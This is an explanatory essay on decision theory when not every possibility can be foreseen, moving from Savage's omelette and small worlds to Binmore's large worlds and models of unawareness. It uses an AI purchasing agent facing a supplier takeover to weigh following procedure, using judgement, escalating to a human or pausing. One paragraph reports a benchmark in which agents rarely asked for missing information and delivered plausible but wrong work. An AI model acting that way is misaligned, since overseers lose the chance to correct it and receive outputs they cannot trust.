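# Deciding when not every possibility can be foreseen: whether AI agents should follow procedures or ask a human

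## The standard model of choice and four responses when it does not fit

Decision theory studies how people and organisations ought to choose when the results of each option are uncertain. Its standard model starts from three lists: the options, the ways the world might be, and what each option would bring about in each of them. Once each way the world might be has a probability and each result has a value, the best option can be calculated. The model doesn't fit when one of the lists is incomplete. People often face such gaps and usually cope, but designers of AI agents (software systems that carry out multi-step tasks on somebody's behalf, and can send messages, change records or spend money along the way) have to decide in advance how their systems will respond. An agent in an unforeseen situation can carry on as instructed, use its own judgement, ask a human, or stop and wait. The question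 is which of these it should do, and what the answer depends on.

### The omelette

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), which gave the model its modern form when it was first published in 1954, gives this example. A husband walks into the kitchen just after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl, and he must either use it now or waste it. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unbroken.

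These three options are his *acts*. A *state* is a way the world might be, described in every relevant respect. Here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. Exactly one state is true, and the cook cannot control which. A *consequence* is the result of an act in a particular state. Savage uses the term for "anything that may happen to the person", from money to the approval of friends. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

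The consequences in the table below are Savage's, but the numbers are added for illustration. Each state has a probability, and each consequence has a *utility*, shown in brackets, which measures how good the cook judges it to be.

| Act | Egg good (probability 0.8) | Egg rotten (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) | 8.0 |
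| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) | 8.6 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) | 7.2 |

On this scale the sixth egg is worth 2, washing a saucer costs 1, and so does the thought of having destroyed a good egg. The zero point and the size of the unit carry no meaning; the relative distances do. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

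EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

This gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for the bowl, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6 for the saucer, and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2 for throwing the egg away. Under the theory, the cook should choose the act with the highest figure, which is using the saucer.

Nobody gives the cook these numbers, and the theory does not require it. As Drechsler (2012) explains in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a short set of axioms will choose as if they had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. One of the axioms is that whoever prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. The probabilities are personal, so two cooks may disagree about the same egg and both be rational.

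If p is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl is worth 10p, breaking it into the saucer is worth 7 + 2p, and throwing it away is worth 8 − p. The saucer is therefore the best choice for any p between 1/3 and 7/8, not just for 0.8. Below 1/3 the cook should throw the egg away, and above 7/8 he is sure enough of it to break it straight into the bowl.

The saucer lets him check the egg before deciding whether to use it. If he could check without losing any utility, he would use the egg when it was good and discard it when it was rotten, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. Without checking, his highest expected utility is 8. Checking is therefore worth up to 1.6 to him, which is more than the 1 he loses by using the saucer.

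Savage, a statistician, works through a longer case in which a shopper is thinking of buying grapes. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the shopper can buy up to three pounds. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. The shopper could also taste a few grapes or ask the woman nearby for her opinion. Her answer is an imperfect guide with five possible values. The best plan is to buy nothing on the worst answer, one pound on either of the next two, two pounds on the fourth and three on the most favourable. This plan has an expected utility of 161/128, or about 1.26, so the shopper should be willing to give up as much as 0.26 in utility for her opinion. An infallible adviser would raise the expected utility to 2, and so would be worth nearly four times as much. A free opinion can never lower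 the expected utility, because the shopper can ignore it, so asking is a mistake only if it takes away more utility than the answer is expected to add.

### The supplier that changed hands

Now suppose an AI agent does the purchasing for a manufacturing client, which has told it to buy a certain part from an approved supplier. Before placing the order, the agent learns that the client's main competitor bought that supplier overnight. An order might show the competitor how much the client is producing, and when. The new owner might deliver late on purpose, or might change nothing. But without the part, the client's production line may stop. Whoever approved the supplier presumably thought about price, quality and delivery times, but nobody wrote a rule for what to do if a competitor bought it.

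The client is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the *agent* acts. Both terms come from the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relation in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Because that definition refers to persons, the legal rules below are a model for AI agents and do not bind them directly. The *overseer* is a person in the client's purchasing office who receives the agent's questions and can approve, correct or stop it. The standing instruction to buy from the approved supplier is a *procedure*, a rule fixed in advance for what to do in a class of situations.

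The agent's difficulty is an *unforeseen contingency*, a relevant state or act that is missing from the decision-maker's list and so has no probability, not even zero. This differs from two kinds of ordinary uncertainty. Under *risk*, the decision-maker knows the possible states and their probabilities, as when long records show that the supplier delivers one order in twenty late. Under *ambiguity*, the decision-maker knows the states but not their probabilities, as when a strike at the supplier is possible but nobody can estimate how likely it is.

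A decision-maker can extend the list of states to cover any doubt they can put into words. Savage considers a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette, and so cannot fill in the table. The remedy is to split the states by combining good or rotten with spoils or does not spoil, which gives four columns instead of two. This does not help a cook who has never considered that one egg might spoil the others, and Savage confined the theory to "small worlds" in which the decision-maker can look at everything beforehand. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson accordingly count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision there and then, without more evidence or reflection.

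A missing act can do as much damage as a missing state. Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, presents the omelette problem with only two acts, breaking the egg into the same bowl or into a new one. The egg is again good with probability 0.8. Using the same bowl has a utility of 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is bad, while using a new bowl has utilities of 4 and 3. Both acts have an expected utility of 3.8, so the cook should be indifferent between them. But on these figures an extra bowl lowers utility by 1, so a five-egg omelette made without one has a utility of 4. The cook could get that omelette by throwing the egg away. This unlisted act is better than both of the others unless he assigns a disutility of 0.25 or more to wasting a good egg, and the two-act calculation doesn't reveal the omission.

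Whoever wrote the procedure did not foresee the takeover, but the purchasing agent can add a column for it after reading the news. The agent still does not know everything a hostile owner might do, or what the client would want done about it.

### Four responses

The agent can follow the procedure and buy, which gives the client what it asked for. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement generally requires an agent to comply with the principal's lawful instructions and stay within its authority. Present models are good at this when a rule is explicit. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested three models on cases where a written rule settled whether to act or to ask. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the "act" cases and on the "ask" cases) was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. But obeying instructions does not always protect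 a human agent. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A purchase of the supplier by the client's main competitor may be such a circumstance.

Alternatively, the agent can use its own judgement. It might buy from another supplier or order only enough for a week. Either would be an *exception*, a departure from a procedure in a case where following it would defeat its purpose. The agent might also decide to place the original order after all, for instance if it finds that the contract fixes the price and keeps order data confidential. Under section 2320 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, human agents may make exceptions if disobedience is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. Montana has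 had the same rule since 1895, according to the history note in Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013). The purchasing agent would struggle to meet either condition, because it is far from clear that switching suppliers serves the client, and a message to the purchasing office takes seconds.

That message would *escalate* the decision, which means handing it to the overseer. It is the agent's version of the saucer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which an agent escalates if its estimated probability of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action's cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The guide lists purchases among the irreversible actions, so this agent would ask. But it would have asked about the same order the day before, when nothing was wrong, and an overseer who approves such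 requests every morning may well approve this one without hearing of the takeover. The formula also has no term for novelty, so an agent that saw no significance in the change of owner would estimate as high a probability of success as before.

Lastly, the agent can hold the order. This is a *safe fallback*, an action chosen in advance, such as pausing, for when the agent can neither decide nor get an answer. Designers often attach a fallback to a question. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a support agent that cannot tell which of a customer's two orders to cancel sends the human a question with fixed options and a default that takes effect if no reply comes within a set time. Whether waiting is safe depends on the case, and the law's emergency rule often supports acting instead. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains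 that an agent who meets unforeseen circumstances and cannot practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss. If the production line will stop tomorrow for want of the part, holding the order would cause the loss.

### Costs, self-knowledge and the overseer

None of the four responses is right in general. The best one depends largely on the possible losses, as it did with the egg. If using the saucer had meant a loss of 3 instead of 1, the cook should not have used it, whatever the probability of a bad egg. The purchasing agent has to weigh the overseer's time and a late order against the harm a wrong order could do, some of which it may be unable to list.

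The agent must also recognize when it needs help, and agents do this far less reliably than their near-perfect scores on explicit rules would suggest. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that AI agents needed for their tasks and measured whether they noticed. The agents passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Mostly they did not ask, and delivered work that was plausible but wrong. These figures date from April 2026, and newer models may do better. Further training that rewarded well-judged questions improved one mid-sized model at both asking and finishing the task, so the weakness does not seem permanent.

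*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's limited attention. It finds that the right choice for each agent depends on whether that person is free and on what the other agents need. When staff are short, managers at OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can already adjust the thresholds at which customer-service agents escalate, so an agent may refer a question to a human on a quiet afternoon but handle the same question itself on a busy evening.

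## Savage's small worlds and Binmore's large worlds

If the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, he will need something else for breakfast. Savage handles this by including the later choice in the act itself. Instead of "break into bowl", the cook chooses among plans such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He then makes a single decision at the start about what to do in every eventuality, instead of a chain of decisions. Savage describes this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

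To follow "look before you leap" in every respect, a person would have to choose now, in full detail, one policy for the rest of their life that covered every state the world might be in. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything like it. He added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, however narrowly they listed the states and acts. So people leave some decisions until they arise. For Savage, this meant choosing a small world and applying his theory there. He had no rule for choosing it and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

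### What a small world leaves out

In one of Savage's examples, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or he can keep the money. Each choice is really a gamble, although the obvious decision table treats its consequence as certain. The convertible is fragile, and is worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had bought neither car, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he bought either.

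Savage builds this into his definition. He starts from a fuller model, the *grand world*, with its own states, probabilities and consequences, and derives the small world from it:

- A small-world state is a group of grand-world states. The groups do not overlap, and together they cover everything.
- A small-world consequence is a grand-world act, which turns out differently in different grand-world states.
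- A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each group.

Drechsler illustrates the definition with a version of the omelette example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. A guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old, so the state "good" splits into "good and fresh" and "good and stale", and the consequence "six-egg omelette" becomes a gamble between a superior omelette and an ordinary one.

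A small world is useful if it gives the same answers as the grand world. Its utilities should equal the expected values of the corresponding grand-world gambles, and the probability of each group of states should be the total probability of the states in it. Savage calls a small world that satisfies his seven axioms and meets both conditions a *microcosm*. One that satisfies the axioms, whether or not it meets the conditions, is a *pseudo-microcosm*. He proved, somewhat to his surprise, that a pseudo-microcosm always meets the condition on utilities but may fail the one on probabilities.

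Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer and a cold one equally likely, and a convertible is worth 10 to him in a warm summer and 5 in a cold one (the numbers are added for illustration). He can choose a ticket that wins the car if the summer is warm or one that wins it if the summer is cold. The warm ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the cold one 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so he takes the warm one. An observer who assumes the car is worth the same to Jones in either summer has to explain the difference between the tickets by probability alone. The observer would wrongly infer that Jones gives a warm summer a probability of 5/(5 + 2.5), or 2/3, rather than 1/2, even though Jones's preferences are consistent.

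Savage's own example is geometrical. The grand-world states are the points (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world distinguishes only x, so each of its states is a vertical line. Its consequences are nothing at all and various multiples of one prize, whose worth h(x, y) is always positive but varies from point to point. This small world satisfies every axiom. The probability it yields for a set B of vertical lines, however, is

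Q(B) = ∫ q(x) dx over B, where q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy ÷ ∬ h(x, y) dx dy

Q(B) is the area of B weighted by the worth of the prize there. For example, if the prize is worth 1/2 + x, the right half of the square has a true probability of 1/2, but Q gives it 5/8. The two probabilities are equal for every B only if the prize has the same average worth on every line.

While Jones bets only for this car, the distorted probability and the fixed value cancel out, so he still ranks the tickets correctly. The error matters once somebody uses the 2/3 for a bet with a different prize, such as cash. Savage saw no danger in an ordinary lottery, where the winning number has no bearing on what a car is worth. But he could find no general test for the error that didn't require knowing the grand world. He thought the chance of being misled was remote, but called the lack of a test "ground for caution".

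### Binmore's argument

In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) calls a world large if it contains bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. For Savage, a small world is a section that someone cuts out of a bigger problem, and people make all their decisions inside one. Binmore instead calls the problem itself small or large. From here on, a small world is a decision problem whose relevant states, acts and consequences can all be considered beforehand, and a large world is one in which some of them cannot be considered until they arise.

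In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore argues that Savage's theory has no special claim to be rational in a large world. The argument has four steps:

1. Savage's axioms require only that a person's judgements be consistent with one another.
2. What makes consistent judgements worth having is the way a person reaches them, by imagining every piece of evidence that might arrive and revising until all the judgements agree.
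3. A person can do this only in a small world.
4. In a large world, therefore, consistency alone does not make a choice rational.

Consistent beliefs can be inaccurate. *Rationality of Belief* describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be deluded. Accurate theories can also be inconsistent with each other. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

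A purchasing manager thinks that an order has a 0.1 chance of arriving late. She also puts the chance of a strike at the supplier at 0.25, and the chance of a late delivery at 0.5 if there is a strike and 0.1 if there isn't. These last three figures imply a 0.2 chance of a late delivery (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1), which conflicts with her first estimate. When she notices this, she changes the figure she trusts least. Savage did the same in Paris, after the economist Maurice Allais caught him giving inconsistent answers to a pair of choices between gambles. If she did this for every possible course of events, she would already have taken all future evidence into account. She would then need Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, only to avoid having to remember all the results. Binmore notes that most modern Bayesians instead start with a set of probabilities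 and derive everything else from it.

But the work soon becomes impossible. Thirty yes-or-no questions about the supplier have more than a billion combinations of answers. A takeover the manager has never thought of is not among them, so it never prompts her to revise anything beforehand. Binmore argues that when it happens, she would be foolish not to think again from scratch, even if her new probabilities differ from those Bayes' rule would have given her.

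Binmore presents this as a reading of Savage, but whether Savage meant it is debatable. Savage's passage about picnics and chess is about choosing a complete plan, and doesn't mention revising beliefs in response to imagined evidence. Binmore's argument can still hold even if this reading of Savage is wrong.

### How defenders of the theory can reply

A defender can accept that nobody finishes the revising and treat the axioms as an ideal to approximate. Savage compares them to logic. Anyone who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything that follows from them could give the ten-thousandth digit of π. Nobody can, yet logic is still useful for finding contradictions. This is a good answer to people who reject the axioms merely because humans fall short of them, but it doesn't show that every step towards consistency improves a decision. The purchasing manager could remove her conflict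 and satisfy the axioms either by raising her overall estimate of a late delivery to 0.2 or by lowering the estimate for a strike from 0.5 to 0.1, and so ignoring strikes altogether.

Binmore compares applying Savage's theory everywhere to using flat geometry on a round earth, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Although a surveyor can calculate how far off a flat map is, Savage could offer no such calculation for a small world.

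Another defence relies on theorems showing that a Bayesian's probabilities converge on the true ones as observations accumulate, whatever the starting probabilities, provided the list of states is finite and each state starts with a positive probability. The graduate student gave zero probability to the possibility that he was not a great economist, so no exam result could change his mind. Nor can evidence raise the probability of a state that is missing from the list. Binmore adds that in a large world there may be no true distribution to converge on.

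It doesn't help either to give every state equal probability on the principle that one has no reason to favour any of them. A manager who lists "on time" and "late" would give a punctual delivery a probability of 1/2. If she added "never", she would give it 1/3. The rule requires a settled list of states, and she doesn't have one.

The reply that any problem can be modelled as small enough is harder to dismiss, because competent people do model problems this way. Sam Savage defends his father's approach along these lines in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He argues that small models teach the arithmetic of uncertainty, and compares this to addition, which an accountant must be able to do even though it won't reveal fraud. He adds that separately built small models can be joined into larger ones, although he doubts that the result will ever cover a large world.

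Anybody can write down a small model of the purchasing problem, but its answer may not hold outside the model. The pseudo-microcosm shows that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that it will. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats an expected-utility calculation as an argument that rests on an analogy, good or bad, between the problem at hand and a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer contrast a manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible with one who designs a flight control system. The soup manufacturer can find the best can by geometry. The aircraft designer can optimise a model too, but the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain to guarantee that the result is the best system. Gigerenzer is known for defending simple rules in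 such conditions.

So Binmore's conclusion holds up, but it is narrow. Someone in a large world cannot justify a choice just by showing that it maximises expected utility in a consistent model. They also need a reason to think the model includes what matters. Experience can provide that reason, and Binmore does not object to statisticians using starting probabilities that have worked well in similar cases. For example, a long delivery record is a sound basis for predicting the next delivery from the same supplier under the same owner.

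### Lower and upper probabilities

*Making decisions in large worlds* describes the second half of Savage's book as an attempt at a different theory for large worlds, which those who know of it usually judge a failure. Savage proposed *minimax regret*. The regret of an act in a state is how far it falls short of the best act in that state, and the rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. With the earlier figures for the omelette, the largest regrets are 8 for the bowl, 1 for the saucer and 3 for throwing the egg away, so the cook uses the saucer.

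In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) rejects this rule because an option that nobody takes can change the choice among the others. Suppose the cook could also bet that the egg is rotten, with a utility of −5 if it is good and 11 if it is rotten. The largest regrets become 11 for the bowl, 4 for the saucer, 3 for throwing the egg away and 15 for the bet. The cook turns down the bet, but having it available makes him throw the egg away, which he would not have done otherwise.

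Binmore's alternative keeps the probabilities a person already has and builds on them. In his example, a blind anthropologist from Mars sits at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. She hears people betting on low numbers (1 to 18) and high numbers (19 to 36), and comes to give each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even, a distinction she had not made before.

She has no probability for "odd and low", but she can put limits on it. Its *lower probability* is that of the largest event inside it to which she has already given a probability. Only the empty event qualifies, so the figure is 0. Its *upper probability* is that of the smallest such event containing it, which is "low", with 1/2. A bet that pays 1 if event E happens and 0 otherwise is then worth

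π(E) = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A cautious person has an α below 1/2. With equal weights the bet on "odd and low" is worth 1/4. These values are not ordinary probabilities. If the anthropologist divided the low numbers into three groups she knew nothing about, a bet on each would be worth 1/4, making 3/4 in all, while a bet on "low" is worth only 1/2.

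Binmore argues that only equal weights are rational. In one bet, a silver coin and a copper coin each land heads with probability h. You win if E happens and the silver coin lands heads, or if E doesn't happen and the copper coin lands heads. Your chance of winning is h in either case, so the bet should be worth h. If Δ is the gap between the upper and lower probabilities of E, the formula values the bet at h × [1 − (1 − 2α)Δ]. When there is a gap, this equals h only if α is 1/2.

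Most people do not behave this way. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. White has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, so with equal weights a bet on white is worth 1/3, the same as a bet on red. Yet people usually prefer red. Binmore reports that this aversion to unknown odds largely disappears in experiments that give subjects little reason to suspect that the draw is rigged, and that asking subjects whether they trust the experimenter increases it. Subjects who suspect cheating may be considering a larger world than the one the experimenter has in mind.

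By 2017 Binmore found a different average more attractive, the geometric mean, which raises the two probabilities to the powers 1 − α and α and multiplies the results. It builds in aversion to ambiguity, but it makes any bet whose lower probability is 0 worthless. The purchasing agent might face a bet that the supplier's new owner will keep the client's order data confidential. If nothing in the agent's earlier probabilities bears on this, the limits are 0 and 1. The bet is then worth 1/2 on the equal-weights formula and 0 on the geometric one, though neither figure reflects any knowledge of the new owner.

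Binmore also sets aside the general problem of scientific induction, where researchers cannot guess which states a future theory will include. His extension applies only after the decision-maker has noticed a new distinction, so it puts no value on possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. It also keeps the old probabilities unchanged. That is reasonable at the roulette table, since a bet on odd numbers does not affect the wheel, but a takeover may well affect deliveries, so a record of one late order in twenty under the old owner may no longer be a guide.

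### Three kinds of uncertainty in a large world

Drechsler separates three ways in which a problem can fail to fit Savage's table. The purchasing agent faces all of them.

| Kind | What the decision-maker lacks | The purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A single definite probability for each state | The new owner may be hostile or may change nothing, and the agent cannot say how likely either is |
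| Option uncertainty | A definite consequence for each act in each state | Under a hostile owner the order might come late, expose the client's production plans, or arrive as usual |
| State-space uncertainty | A complete list of states | Nobody listed a takeover when writing the procedure, and the agent has not listed everything a hostile owner might do |

A determined Bayesian will try to reduce all of these to ordinary probabilities. Savage's remedy for option uncertainty is to split the states, here into "hostile and late", "hostile and exposes plans" and so on. The agent then needs a probability for each state but has little to base it on, so option uncertainty has become ambiguity. The agent could instead describe the consequence loosely, as "an order placed with a hostile supplier", but then it would not know what utility to assign to it.

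Ambiguity can be removed in the same way. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought there was no ambiguity to remove, because people's probabilities are their own opinions and they know them all equally well. Others average over the possible probabilities. In the urn example, if every probability of white from 0 to 2/3 is equally likely, the average is 1/3. The economist David Schmeidler objected that such a number doesn't show how much information it is based on. Someone may give heads a probability of 1/2 after a thousand tosses of a coin, or because they know nothing about the coin, and most people would rather bet on the tested one. Drechsler concludes that these methods move uncertainty from one part of the table to another without reducing the total.

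This treatment works for only some state-space uncertainty. Drechsler treats a missing state as option uncertainty if it leads to a consequence that the decision-maker has already listed elsewhere, but this isn't possible if the consequence is missing too. Her example is the nuclear meltdown that followed the tsunami in Japan. People knew what a meltdown was but did not think to include one in their decisions. The takeover involves both cases. Whoever approved the supplier had considered late deliveries, so a procedure for them would still be some use under a hostile owner. But a competitor reading the client's production plans from its orders was a new consequence as well as a new state. A catch-all state called "something else" would have marked the gap without showing what to do about it.

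### Whether chess is small or large

Savage names chess as a game that nobody can plan in full, while Binmore says that a game counts as a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition". Both have a point, because the rules of chess fix every possible position, legal move and result, but no human player can go through them all. Since a small world is one whose possibilities can all be considered beforehand, chess is a large world for a human player, and noughts and crosses is a small one.

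Binmore's argument supports this answer. He allows that an event can surprise a person who lacked the capacity to explore its implications, and he warns against assuming that players can do every calculation instantly and without effort. Most chess games include surprises of this kind.

Still, chess is large only because there is too much to calculate. A player who looks further ahead will miss less, and can recognise even the most surprising move as one the rules already allowed. But the purchasing agent's original table had no column for the takeover, so no amount of further calculation with it would have revealed that possibility.

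## What it means for a possibility to be unforeseen

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) calls a possibility unforeseen if the decision-maker doesn't think of it at the time of choosing, even if it would have come to mind with more time. *Unawareness* means not having such a possibility in mind. An unforeseen possibility need not be unimaginable. Whoever wrote the client's purchasing procedure could easily have thought of a takeover of the supplier, and would have understood at once if a colleague had asked what to do in that case.

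### Unforeseen events and events with zero probability

Suppose the colleague says only that a competitor might or might not buy the supplier. That is true whatever happens, so it gives the author no reason to change any probability. An author who had considered a takeover and given it a probability of zero would leave the procedure as it was, but one who had never thought of a takeover might add a clause about changes of ownership. Dekel and colleagues use this difference to test whether a contingency was unforeseen. If it was, an uninformative statement about it can change the decision.

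The distinction affects how people draw up contracts. A one-year contract can be preferable to a ten-year one partly because people can more easily think of what might go wrong within a year. Someone who gave every overlooked event a probability of zero would see no risk in leaving those events out of the ten-year contract, so they would not have this reason to prefer the shorter one.

Many oversights do no harm. A commuter choosing a route to work doesn't think about every building site and ambulance, but this doesn't matter if she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. The supplier's delivery record covers ordinary mishaps in the same way, whether or not anybody listed them. It doesn't cover the risk that a competitor learns the client's production plans, because that harm doesn't show up in delivery times.

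Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses people's choices between bets to distinguish being unaware of an event from being certain that it won't happen. An event is *null* for someone if their choices never depend on what an act pays when the event happens. If a cook is certain that an egg is good, "rotten" is null for him, but "not rotten" isn't, because his choices depend on what each act pays if the egg is good. For somebody who is unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null. The test is hard to carry out because offering someone a bet on an event, such as a takeover, requires mentioning that event. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, points out that describing an act may itself change what a person has in mind.

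### Why one list of states leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a single list of states. In each state, a person considers some states possible, and they know an event if it happens in all the states they consider possible. In the usual version, people who don't know something always know that they don't know it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento last season. He can go through the pairs of teams and notice which results he is missing. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

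The simplest fix is to drop the requirement that people know what they don't know. The economist John Geanakoplos did this in an example about a scientist who has never considered that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, her routine experiment gives a strange result and she discovers the fact; otherwise she learns nothing. The model represents the second case by having her consider both states possible. But this means she considers it possible that the ozone layer is disintegrating, even though she is supposed never to have thought of it.

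Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that the trouble is general. They put three conditions on unawareness:

1. A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
2. A person who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
3. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event, though they may know that they are unaware of something.

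In the standard model, knowledge has two further properties. People know whatever is true in every state (*necessitation*), and if one event cannot happen without another, anyone who knows that the first has happened also knows that the second has (*monotonicity*). Given the three conditions, necessitation implies that nobody is ever unaware of anything, and monotonicity, even without necessitation, implies that anyone who is unaware of something knows nothing.

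The proof is short. Write K(E) for the states in which the person knows E, U(E) for those in which they are unaware of it, and ¬ for "not". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(all states)

Suppose the author of the procedure is unaware of the takeover. By condition 1, she is unaware of being unaware. Condition 2, applied to that second unawareness, implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the takeover. But by condition 3 she never knows that she is unaware of it, so "she doesn't know she is unaware" is true in every state. So she doesn't know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation. The other result follows from monotonicity. Every event implies what is true in every state, so if she knew any event, she would know that too. Since she doesn't, she knows no event.

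According to Dekel and colleagues, the result arises because the states in such a model are both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. Savage's table is similar, since the cook and whoever draws up the table use the same columns. A model of unawareness has to give the person a more limited set of descriptions than the analyst has.

Schipper, with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, does this with several lists of states. In the purchasing case, a poor list would contain only "on time" and "late", while a rich one would also record whether anyone had bought the supplier. Removing the ownership information turns each rich state into a poor one. In a poor state, "taken over" is neither true nor false, because the state doesn't include ownership. This blocks the last step of the proof. "She doesn't know she is unaware of the takeover" now holds in every state that records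 ownership, rather than in every state, and an author who thinks only in terms of poor states doesn't know even this weaker claim.

This is a good way for an outsider to describe the author's unawareness, but it wouldn't have helped her find the gap, because the analyst has to supply the richest list and the author doesn't have it.

### Expecting a surprise without naming it

Condition 3 allows for a person who expects to be surprised but can't say by what. Such a person can even assign a probability to being surprised. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) starts from a problem familiar to biologists, that of judging how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to an unrecorded species. They can assign a probability to that event even though they can't assign one to each undiscovered species.

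Suppose T observations have turned up k different kinds of thing, and kind j has come up n(j) times. One family of rules gives

P(next is a new kind) = (αk + θ) ÷ (T + θ)

P(next is kind j) = (n(j) − α) ÷ (T + θ)

The number θ represents how strongly the person expected novelty at the start. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, represents how much each past novelty raises the expectation of another.

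Suppose the purchasing office has placed 45 orders, of which 36 arrived on time and 9 late. The oldest rule of this kind, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, sets α = 0 and θ = 1. It gives a probability of 1/46, or about 0.02, that the next order will turn out in some way the office has never seen. With α still 0 and θ = 5, that probability is 5/50, or 0.10, which leaves 0.72 for "on time" and 0.18 for "late". Raising α to 1/2 while keeping θ at 5 increases the probability of something new to 0.12.

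The office's record doesn't determine which of these figures is right. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from the bets they would accept, but this doesn't establish whether the person's beliefs are accurate. The rules also assume that every observation comes about in much the same way, so that the order in which the kinds appeared doesn't matter. A change of owner would break that assumption. Even a well-founded 0.10 doesn't indicate what the surprise will be or how serious its consequences will be.

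### Reverse Bayesianism

When a decision-maker discovers an unforeseen possibility, they have to add it to the states they had already considered. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, since it only removes states from an existing list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding states, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the old events keep their probabilities relative to one another.

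The purchasing manager began with a probability of 0.8 for "on time" and 0.2 for "late", a ratio of four to one. She then thinks of a takeover and gives it a probability of 0.10. That leaves 0.90 for the old states, which she must divide into 0.72 and 0.18 to keep the ratio. "On time" and "late" now mean on time and late without a takeover. If she later learns that there has been no takeover, she uses Bayes' rule and returns to her original probabilities, 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8 and 0.18 ÷ 0.90 = 0.2.

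Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the 0.10. When the discovery splits an old state instead of adding a new one, it requires the old state's total probability to stay the same. If the manager realises that "late" covers both accidents and deliberate delay, their probabilities must still add up to 0.2.

The species rules behave the same way. After an unprecedented 46th order, the formula with θ = 5 gives "on time" a probability of 36/51 and "late" 9/51, so the ratio is still four to one. Schipper proves that the whole two-parameter family preserves such ratios, although other rules that don't depend on the sequence of observations may not.

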